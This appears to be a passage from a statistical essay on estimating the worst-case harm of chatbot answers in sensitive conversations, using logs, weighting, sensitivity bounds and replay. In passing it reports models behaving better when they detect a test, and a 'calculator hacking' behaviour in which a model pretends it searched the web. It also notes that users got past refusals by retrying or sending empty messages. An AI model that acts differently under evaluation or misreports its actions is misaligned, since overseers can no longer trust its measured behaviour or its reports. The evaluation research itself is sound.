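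The group average and its worst cases may move in opposite directions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), GPT-5.1 Thinking handled emotional reliance better than its predecessor in live traffic, with high statistical confidence. But it scored lower on the hard test, which is closer to a worst case (0.785 against 0.812). If that test has about 1,000 conversations, the gap is one and a half standard errors, so it may be noise. GPT-5.1 Instant also did better in live traffic and worse on the hard test for psychosis and mania. Its fall on the hard test, from 0.944 to 0.883, is too large to be noise, but the improvement in live traffic is uncertain.

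### Severe answers to ordinary-looking requests

A group defined in advance leaves out harm that nobody expected. Suppose a million answers include 90 failures in the three categories, each with a harm score of 50, and 60 failures elsewhere, each with a score of 90. An update cuts the 90 failures to 27 but doesn't change the other 60. Average harm in the group falls by 70%. A tail estimate over all answers would show both this improvement and that the 60 worst answers are as harmful as before.

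OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that a request that looks ordinary on its own can mean something different after earlier signs of distress, sometimes in a separate conversation. Transluce found that many of the remaining problems arise when a model treats a user's situation as a practical task. For example, recent models will help with creative writing even when the details suggest that the story is about the user's own suicide.

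In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable in long, difficult conversations about self-harm. In May 2026, it reported that further changes had raised safe answers by 50% in long conversations where the risk became clear only gradually. A rate can rise by half only if it starts at 67% or lower, so at least a third of the answers in the newer test were unsafe before the changes. The two tests contained different conversations, and a high score on the first evidently did not guarantee one on the second.

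Monitoring of live conversations can also miss failures. Stamatis and colleagues, most of whom work for the company behind the mental-health chatbot Ash, examined 20,000 real conversations with it. They found three mentions of self-injury that did not lead to an offer of crisis resources. But clinicians reviewed only conversations that an automated judge had flagged and Ash's own safety classifier had missed. The reported failure rate among flagged conversations (0.38%) implies that the judge flagged about 790, so no clinician checked the other 19,000 or so. If one in 1,000 of those contained a missed risk, there would be 19 more failures.

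A tail estimate has the same problem if the judge scores one message at a time, because the judge will give low harm scores to the same answers that the detector overlooked. Scoring them properly requires the whole conversation, and sometimes earlier ones, which makes it expensive to score hundreds of thousands of answers and raises privacy problems.

### What pass-or-fail grading leaves out

OpenAI's measure counts every answer that falls short of its guidelines, whether it omits a helpline or encourages a delusion. Suppose that 95 of 100 failures in August were mild lapses with a harm score of 10, and the other five were dangerous answers with a score of 90. A 65% fall would leave 35 failures.

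| Failures that remain | Pass-or-fail result | Total harm (1,400 before) |
|---|---|---|
| 35 mild | 65% fewer | 350 |
| 30 mild, 5 dangerous | 65% fewer | 750 |
| 35 dangerous | 65% fewer | 3,150 |

The last row is unlikely, but the middle row is quite plausible, because training may remove the common, mild lapses first and leave the dangerous answers as frequent as before.

An answer can also be good in one respect and bad in another. Axios' *Study* (2026), a news report on Transluce's evaluation, describes models that urge a user to seek support but still supply the harmful material the user asked for. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports that chatbots are good at spotting distress but often fail to refer users to help. Transluce scores 14 behaviours separately, so its results show such combinations, which a single pass-or-fail score would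 hide.

Grading severity is possible but difficult. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) matches mental-health conditions with clinical scales, such as the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale. These scales measure how ill or at risk a person is, so graders would still need to judge how much an answer could worsen that illness or risk. Kirgis and colleagues rated the strength of each behaviour from 1 to 3, and the correlation between their two human graders was only 0.41.

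They also describe a "long tail" in how far GPT-5 raised the emotional stakes, because the average per answer was 0.28 and the standard deviation between conversations was 0.44. But they ran only 14 conversations with GPT-5 on the website, and both figures would be the same if four of those conversations averaged about 1 and the other ten had no escalation. The figures are therefore weak evidence of rare, extreme escalation.

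### What else changed between August and October

The live-traffic figures compare one period with another, and OpenAI changed more than the model between them. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), published on 2 September, announced parental controls and the routing of sensitive conversations to reasoning models within a month. In late September, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, wrote that tests of the routing had started (quoted in Willison, 2025). Routing also confounds the comparison because it changes which messages the default model answers. For suicide and self-harm, OpenAI attributes the 65% fall to both the new model and additional safeguards.

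The users may have changed too. Suppose that in August half of the flagged messages came from people in acute crisis, where the model failed 20% of the time, and half from people with milder problems, where it failed 4% of the time. The overall failure rate would be 12%. If in October only a quarter of the flagged messages came from people in acute crisis, the same model would fail 8% of the time and appear to have improved by a third. A detector that started to flag more of the milder messages would have the same effect.

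Changes in measurement can be just as large. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) and the GPT-5.1 document published 16 days later report different scores for the same August and October models on tests of the same name.

| Test | August model, first score | October model, first score | August model, second score | October model, second score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm: intent | 0.874 | 0.933 | 0.893 | 0.893 |
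| Self-harm: instructions | 0.805 | 0.890 | 0.858 | 0.943 |
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 0.273 | 0.926 | 0.251 | 0.944 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.507 | 0.976 | 0.688 | 0.986 |

In the first row, failures fell by 47% according to the first scores and not at all according to the second. OpenAI gave no reason for the difference. The result for emotional reliance is more consistent. The August model's score rose by 18 points, but failures fell by about 95% according to both sets of scores.

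Testing both models on the same conversations removes the effect of changing users, but the choice of conversations can still bias the comparison. OpenAI built its hard tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. A new model would probably do better on these cases even if it were no safer overall, just as it would on prompts chosen for their bad answers in a single run.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock et al., 2026) found such an improvement without a new model. The researchers collected conversations from 18 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, and had GPT-4o answer the same messages. The new answers showed much less harmful behaviour than the originals, although GPT-4o had written most of those too. Moore and colleagues expected this because they had selected harmful conversations, and they say missing system prompts or memory may also have contributed.

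Retesting a model that did not get the update is a useful check. Kirgis and colleagues tested GPT-5 and GPT-4o through OpenAI's API in early October and compared the results with a mid-August test that used the same opening prompts. In August, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour, and by October the proportions had roughly reversed. GPT-4o hardly changed, so a shift in the grading or the simulated users probably doesn't explain the reversal. They present the reversal as a warning about unstable models, but the timing suggests they may have measured OpenAI's update.

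Random assignment would separate the update's effect from the effects of most other changes. OpenAI ran randomised tests of GPT-5.1 on live traffic, but they were fairly small and undesired answers are so rare that the results had wide error bars. Larger tests seem feasible. A test arm with 1% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users would include about 5,600 people a week with signs of psychosis or mania. If 1% of those people got a severe answer from the old model and 0.35% from the new one, the expected counts would be 56 and 20, a difference of about four standard errors. Detecting a smaller fall, from 56 to 50, would take more than 20 times as many people, and half of them would have to keep using the model that OpenAI believed to be worse.

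## Logged conversations: mitigations not assigned at random

Developers who have not run a randomised test still have logs of real conversations. But these logs can be misleading, because developers tend to apply mitigations to the requests that look most dangerous, as OpenAI did when it began routing sensitive conversations to reasoning models.

Suppose a log contains 100,000 requests, 90% of them ordinary and 10% risky. Ordinary requests lead to severe harm 0.1% of the time without a mitigation and 0.05% with it. For risky requests, the rates are 5% and 2%. The mitigation helps with both kinds, but the system applies it to 10% of ordinary requests and 80% of risky ones.

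Applying the mitigation to every request instead of none would cut the rate of severe outputs from 0.59% to 0.245%. But in the raw log, 0.97% of mitigated outputs are severe, against 0.22% of unmitigated ones, so the mitigation seems to make severe harm more than four times as common. Tail means have the same problem. If severe outputs score 100 and all others score 1, the mitigation would lower the worst-1% mean from 59.4 to 25.3, but the raw log gives 96.8 with the mitigation and 22.6 without it. It would also lower the overall mean from 1.58 to 1.24, but the raw log gives 1.96 with it and 1.22 without it, so choosing a different measure of harm does not solve the problem.

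### Weighting the log

The raw comparison fails because 47% of the mitigated requests are risky, compared with 2% of the unmitigated ones. An analyst can correct this with the propensity score, which is the probability that a request with given recorded features receives the mitigation. Here it is 0.1 for ordinary requests and 0.8 for risky ones. The analyst weights each mitigated output by 1 divided by its propensity score, and each unmitigated output by 1 divided by (1 minus its propensity score). *Causal Inference for Quantile Treatment Effects* (2021) traces this weighting to a 1952 method for surveys that reach some people more often than others.

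| Outputs | Number | Severe | Weight | Weighted number | Weighted severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitigated, ordinary | 9,000 | 4.5 | 10 | 90,000 | 45 |
| Mitigated, risky | 8,000 | 160 | 1.25 | 10,000 | 200 |
| Unmitigated, ordinary | 81,000 | 81 | 1.11 | 90,000 | 90 |
| Unmitigated, risky | 2,000 | 100 | 5 | 10,000 | 500 |

After weighting, each arm represents all 100,000 requests. The weighted counts of severe outputs are 245 with the mitigation and 590 without it, which give the correct rates.

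The weights can be used to recover the whole distribution of harm as well as its mean. To find a quantile, the analyst ranks one arm's outputs from worst to best and adds up their weights until they reach the chosen share of the total. The tail mean is the weighted average score of the outputs counted. For the worst 1%, that means 1,000 units of weight. Without the mitigation, 590 units belong to outputs that score 100 and 410 to outputs that score 1, so the mean is 59.4. With the mitigation, 245 units belong to outputs that score 100 and 755 to outputs that score 1, so the mean is 25.3. The CTATE is therefore about −34, compared with +74 in the raw log. Repeating the calculation at every share gives a test of dominance.

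*Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (Wan, Li and Wu, 2026) uses the same two steps to choose between decision rules from logged data, estimating the weighted distribution once and then calculating any risk measure needed from it. The paper's error bounds show why tails are harder to estimate. On a scale from 0 to 100, an error of 0.1 percentage points in the estimated distribution can move the overall mean by at most 0.1 points, but the mean of the worst 1% by up to 10.

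Weighting also reduces precision. The mitigated ordinary requests produce only four or five severe outputs, and each counts ten times. The standard error of the estimated effect is about 1.4 times what a randomised test on the same number of requests would give, so the 100,000 logged requests give about the same precision as 50,000 randomised ones.

### Doubly robust estimates

The weights are right only if the propensity scores are right. Doubly robust estimation adds a second model, which predicts harm from a request's features. In large samples, the estimate is correct if either the propensity model or the harm model is correct.

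For a tail mean, the second model predicts how far the harm score exceeds a threshold b. Write p(X) for the propensity score of a request with features X, m(X) for its predicted excess with the mitigation, and A = 1 if the request received the mitigation (otherwise A = 0). The estimated mean excess is the average over all requests of

m(X) + A × (max(H − b, 0) − m(X)) / p(X)

T₁(s) is this average divided by s, plus b, with b chosen to make the total as small as possible, as in the tail-mean formula from the first section. The first term of the average is a prediction for every request, including those without the mitigation. The second term uses the mitigated requests to correct the predictions.

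Suppose the second model wrongly predicts severe harm for 3% of mitigated risky requests instead of 2%. The average prediction over all requests is then 0.345%. In the logs, the rate of severe harm among mitigated risky requests is one percentage point lower than predicted, and after weighting, these requests represent a tenth of all requests. The correction therefore subtracts 0.1 percentage points, which gives the true rate of 0.245%. If the predictions are right but the propensity scores are wrong, the prediction errors average zero in both groups, so the wrong weights don't bias the estimate.

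Kallus, Mao and Uehara (2019), in *Localized Debiased Machine Learning*, derive equations of this kind for quantiles and tail means. Nobody knows the right b in advance, so a direct approach would have to predict the whole distribution of harm for every kind of request. They avoid this by getting a rough value of b from simple weighting and then training the second model at that value only.

### Whether the log records the reasons

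Both methods assume that the log contains everything that influenced both the use of the mitigation and the harm. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes how this assumption can fail in systems that route questions between models. Harder questions may go to the larger model, which then looks worse than it is. The paper treats it as an open question whether the prompt and the rest of the logged context are enough to correct for this.

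*Causal LLM Routing* (Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis, 2025) trains a router on logs in which only one model answered each question, and uses doubly robust estimates for the missing answers. It assumes that the logs record everything that influenced both the old router's choice of model and the outcome. It reports that routing was substantially worse without an adjustment for how the old router made its choices. The study estimates the average of accuracy minus cost, so it shows that the adjustment matters for routing but does not test it on harm.

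A developer knows more about who got the mitigation than economists knew about who enrolled in job training, because the router is the developer's own software, but this knowledge is of limited help in comparing the two groups. If the router applies a fixed rule to the prompt, an analyst who controls for everything the rule used will find that every propensity score is 0 or 1, so there are no comparable conversations with and without the mitigation. An analyst who controls for less, such as only whether a request counts as risky, will find scores like 0.8. But then the analyst can't tell from the log why the other 20% didn't get the mitigation, and they may have been the milder requests.

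Logs are most useful when the rule for applying the mitigation is deliberately partly random and the software records the probabilities. Randomly offering the mitigation could also serve as an instrument, as a random offer did in the job-training study.

### Refusals that depend on chance

Language models' answers to the same prompt vary, so whether a model refuses is partly random. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, uses this randomness to estimate how refusals affect users. When people send a model nearly the same risky prompt many times, it may refuse some requests and answer others. For example, ten conversations with a version of GPT-4 opened with an identical request for a disturbing cartoon episode, and the model refused nine times.

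Kireyev used two public collections of conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, and kept the conversations whose first message a moderation tool rated at least slightly concerning. The treatment was a refusal in the model's first answer, and the outcome was whether the user then sent another message. A doubly robust estimate adjusted for the moderation score and for the prompt's content, which a language model converted into 1,024 numbers.

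The 15 models were studied in 19 combinations of model and dataset, and the estimates were precise enough in 13. In seven of the 13, a refusal significantly reduced the share of users who continued, by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. When a different judge decided which answers were refusals, six of the seven reductions remained significant, though that check did not account for many conversations coming from the same users.

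Adjustment made a large difference for some models. Users of Koala-13b were 21 points less likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer, but after adjustment the estimated effect of the refusal was 3 points and not significant. Kireyev's explanation is that people who send riskier prompts are less likely to continue whatever the model does.

The study's outcome is re-engagement and its estimate is an average, so it provides no evidence about the tail of harm. To study that tail, an analyst would have to give each conversation a harm score that also covers the later answers. Scoring only the first answer would record a conversation as harmless even if the model refused at first and then complied. Of the non-empty messages that users sent after a refusal, 78% repeated the request or escalated it. In one GPT-3.5 dataset, 41% of the messages after a refusal were empty, which made the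 model try again, and in a spot check it often then produced what it had refused.

The analyst would also need to compare weighted tail means instead of averages, which would take far more data. The largest combination had 36,410 conversations, of which about 30,500 did not begin with a refusal. If one in 1,000 of those led to severe harm, the comparison would be based on about 30 severe cases.

### Requests that a filter always stops

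This method fails when a model refuses too consistently. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of its risky prompts, and for nearly half of them the estimated probability of refusal was above 90%. Kireyev estimated the effect on re-engagement at −24.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −36.1 to −12.9. Removing prompts with a refusal probability below 10% or above 90% shrank the estimate to −18.0. Kireyev left this model out of the main results and notes that the models an operator most wants to audit may have the least informative logs.

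The missing condition is overlap, which requires every kind of request to sometimes get the mitigation and sometimes not. A filter that reliably stops the most dangerous requests violates this condition by design. The log then contains no unfiltered answers to these requests, although those answers may be the worst the system can produce.

Suppose a filter always acts on the 500 most dangerous of 100,000 requests and acts on some of the others. Weighting the log shows that the other 99,500 requests would produce 200 severe outputs without the filter and 100 with it. The 500 most dangerous requests produce 50 severe outputs with the filter, but nobody knows how many they would produce without it. The worst-1% mean without the filter is 20.8 if none of the 500 would produce a severe output, and 70.3 if all of them would. With the filter it is 15.9, so the CTATE is between −5 and −54. Uncertainty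 about the same 500 requests makes the overall mean uncertain by only half a point.

More logs of the same kind will not narrow that range. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (2026), a survey of related problems across the sciences, argues that a range is the correct answer in such cases and does not indicate a weak method.

Analysts often cap very large weights or drop the requests that cause them. *Estimating quantile treatments without strict overlap* (Avella Medina, Davis and Samorodnitsky, 2025) shows that capping the weights improves quantile estimates when some propensity scores are close to zero. The estimates still improve slowly with more data. If the scores near zero have a tail index of 1.5, halving the error takes eight times as many observations instead of the usual four. Neither approach helps with the 500 requests, because they are always filtered, and dropping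 them would remove the cases the developer built the filter for.

Wan and colleagues keep such requests and assume the worst possible outcome for them. This is cautious when choosing a new system, because it makes a system with little data look bad. But when a filter is already in use, the system with missing data is the one without the filter, so assuming the worst makes the filter look as good as possible and gives the −54. To estimate the filter's benefit cautiously, a developer should assume that the 500 unfiltered answers would have been harmless, which gives −5.

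Other approaches replace the missing data with an assumption or change the question:

- *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) separates the requests with overlap from those without it and bounds the outcomes of the second group by assuming that similar cases have similar outcomes. For harmful answers this is doubtful, since rewording a request can greatly raise the chance of one, as Angell and colleagues found.
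- *DOLCE* (2025) describes methods that ask about a smaller change, such as making the filter slightly less likely to act wherever it already acts only some of the time. The log can answer that question, but the answer does not show what the filter does for the most dangerous requests.
- If a filter acts above a certain classifier score, an analyst can compare requests just above the threshold with those just below it. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (2022) uses this design to study how automated moderation on social media affects users' later behaviour. It estimates the effect at the threshold, while the most dangerous requests are probably far above it.

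### Allowing for hidden confounders

Even with overlap, the log may omit a confounder, something that affected both which requests got the mitigation and which led to harm. Sensitivity analysis measures how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to change the conclusion. A common version, which the statistician Zhiqiang Tan proposed in 2006, expresses that strength as a number Λ. Λ = 1 means no hidden confounding. For yes-or-no harm, Λ = 2 means that, among requests that look alike in the log, those that got the mitigation could have been anywhere from half to twice as likely as the others to lead to severe harm if both groups had been treated the same way.

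Most work on this model covers only average effects. *A General Approach to Relaxing Unconfoundedness* (Masten, Poirier and Ren, 2025) extends it to whole distributions. For each potential outcome, the paper derives a best-case and a worst-case distribution that fit both the data and the chosen Λ. These distributions give the tightest possible bounds on any quantity that never falls when every quantile rises. The tail mean has this property, though it is not among the paper's eleven examples.

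The table applies the method to the 100,000 requests from the beginning, ignoring sampling error.

| Λ | Worst-1% mean without the mitigation | Worst-1% mean with it | CTATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.4 | 25.3 | −34 |
| 2 | 39.2 to 99.9 | 21.3 to 33.2 | −79 to −6 |
| 3 | 32.4 to 100 | 19.9 to 41.2 | −80 to +9 |

The mitigation still improves the tail for any Λ up to about 2.4. That is reassuring only if the router detected little about each request beyond what the log records. For comparison, the log records which requests were risky, and without that information Λ would have had to be about 11 to cover the truth. A router that separates risky from ordinary requests that well can probably also separate the worst risky requests from the milder ones, so a hidden factor of 2.4 seems quite possible.

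Kireyev reports a related measure of how much a hidden factor would have to change the odds of refusal between two matched prompts to overturn a result. By a common convention, a result that survives a factor of 3 is strong. Four of the seven significant losses meet that standard in at least one of two matching designs.

*Hidden Tails* (2026) derives the tightest bounds on a tail mean for a related problem, in which a prediction model's errors are observed in only some cases. One model is certainly better than another if the upper bound on its tail mean is below the other's lower bound. In the table, the mitigated system passes this test at Λ = 2 and fails it at Λ = 3.

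The bounds can be hard to estimate. *Partial Identification of Causal Effects for Endogenous Continuous Treatments* (2025) finds that even bounds on average effects depend on the tail of the outcome distribution. The more confounding is assumed, the more the bounds depend on the tail and the more data they need. This is a serious limitation for severe harms, because they are rare.

The logged data cannot determine Λ, but a small randomised test can rule out values that are too low. *Hidden yet quantifiable* (2023) similarly uses randomised trials to find a lower bound on the strength of confounding in observational data. For example, if a test on part of the traffic gives an effect of −60, the log's estimate of −34 is wrong by more than chance can explain, and only values of Λ large enough to allow −60 remain plausible. A test that agrees with the log is weaker evidence about Λ, because the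 effects of hidden factors may have cancelled out or may be limited to traffic outside the test.

### Randomised tests and their cost

A randomised test needs no assumption about hidden confounders, and its results reflect how users react, but it leaves one arm without the mitigation. With the rates in the example, a test needs about 5,500 requests per arm for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The unmitigated arm would produce about 32 severe outputs and the mitigated arm about 13, so the test would expose users to about 19 severe outputs that the mitigation would have prevented.

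Restricting the test to risky requests cuts the sample to about 600 per arm, but the number of additional severe outputs barely changes, from 19 to 18, because precision depends mainly on the number of severe outputs.

Kireyev makes a similar objection to experiments on refusals, in which one arm has to answer risky prompts that the model would otherwise refuse. Companies that use another developer's model through an API usually can't run these experiments, because they don't control what it refuses.

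Applying a mitigation at random to some of the requests that currently go without it avoids this problem, provided that the mitigation does no harm of its own. In the example, this would improve the estimate for ordinary requests, because the log has few mitigated outputs for them. It would provide no new information about requests that the filter always stops.

### Replaying the same requests through both systems

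In offline replay, the developer has each system answer the same logged requests and scores the answers without sending them to users. Every request then has a score from both systems, so overlap holds throughout, and it no longer matters why the original system applied the mitigation to some requests and not others. In the filter example, the developer could generate unfiltered answers to the 500 requests and count how many are severe.

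In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested replay at OpenAI on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They kept each conversation up to a user's message and had a new model write the next answer. An automated judge then measured how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour occurred. After each model's release, the researchers compared these rates with the rates in live traffic.

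When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, replay predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. For the categories of forbidden content that OpenAI also tests with deliberately difficult prompts, replay was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts. Replay also seems less likely than ordinary tests to make a model recognise that it is being tested and behave unusually well as a result. A detector classified about 99% or more of conversations from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5% of real conversations and a similar share of replayed ones.

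The predicted rates were less accurate than the predicted directions, and were typically within a factor of two to five of the real rates. For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model did about as well overall. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but live traffic had 35.2, 21 times as many. Williams and colleagues trace most of the large errors to differences between the replay software and the live system, such as how tools behave. Without these differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

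Errors of this size matter less if the developer replays both systems. Suppose each system produces only one twenty-first as many severe outputs in replay as it would in live traffic. The ratio of severe outputs between the two systems is still right, although the CTATE is 21 times too small. If the developer instead compares the new system in replay with the old one in live traffic, a useless mitigation appears to eliminate 95% of severe harm.

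### What replay leaves out

Williams and colleagues replay only the next answer. Simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement in their preliminary experiments, but they were trying to predict the rates of many kinds of misbehaviour after a change of model. A mitigation that refuses more often may change what users do next. Replaying only the next answer would count each refusal as a success, but in Kireyev's data most users who continued after a refusal tried again or escalated.

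The error can also be in the opposite direction, because each replayed conversation contains the old system's earlier answers. Replay may therefore test the new system on crises that the new system would have prevented, like those in the previous section's example.

The sample also has gaps, because Williams and colleagues had to leave out conversations with file attachments, temporary chats, business accounts and users who had not agreed to the use of their data. If severe harm is more common in temporary chats, for example, the measured tail will be too mild. Outside researchers usually have no access to a company's logs, but they can replay public conversations. Rates predicted from 2023 and 2024 WildChat conversations were wrong by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for rates predicted from recent ChatGPT traffic.

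A simple replay will probably miss very rare failures. In an example from Williams and colleagues, a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, so a replay of one million has only about a 10% chance of containing it. They suggest sampling dangerous conversations more often and correcting for this afterwards with the same kind of weights used to adjust the logs. In the example with 100,000 requests, the developer could replay all 10,000 risky requests and one in ten of the ordinary ones, counting each ordinary output ten times. Those 19,000 requests would still produce about 509 of the 590 severe outputs expected without the mitigation.

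This works only if the developer can tell which requests are dangerous and users have already sent some like them. When a new model can use tools that the old one lacked, the old logs contain no requests that depend on those tools. The logs also lack any attacks that people invent in response to a new filter, so neither weighting nor replay can measure how the filter performs against them.
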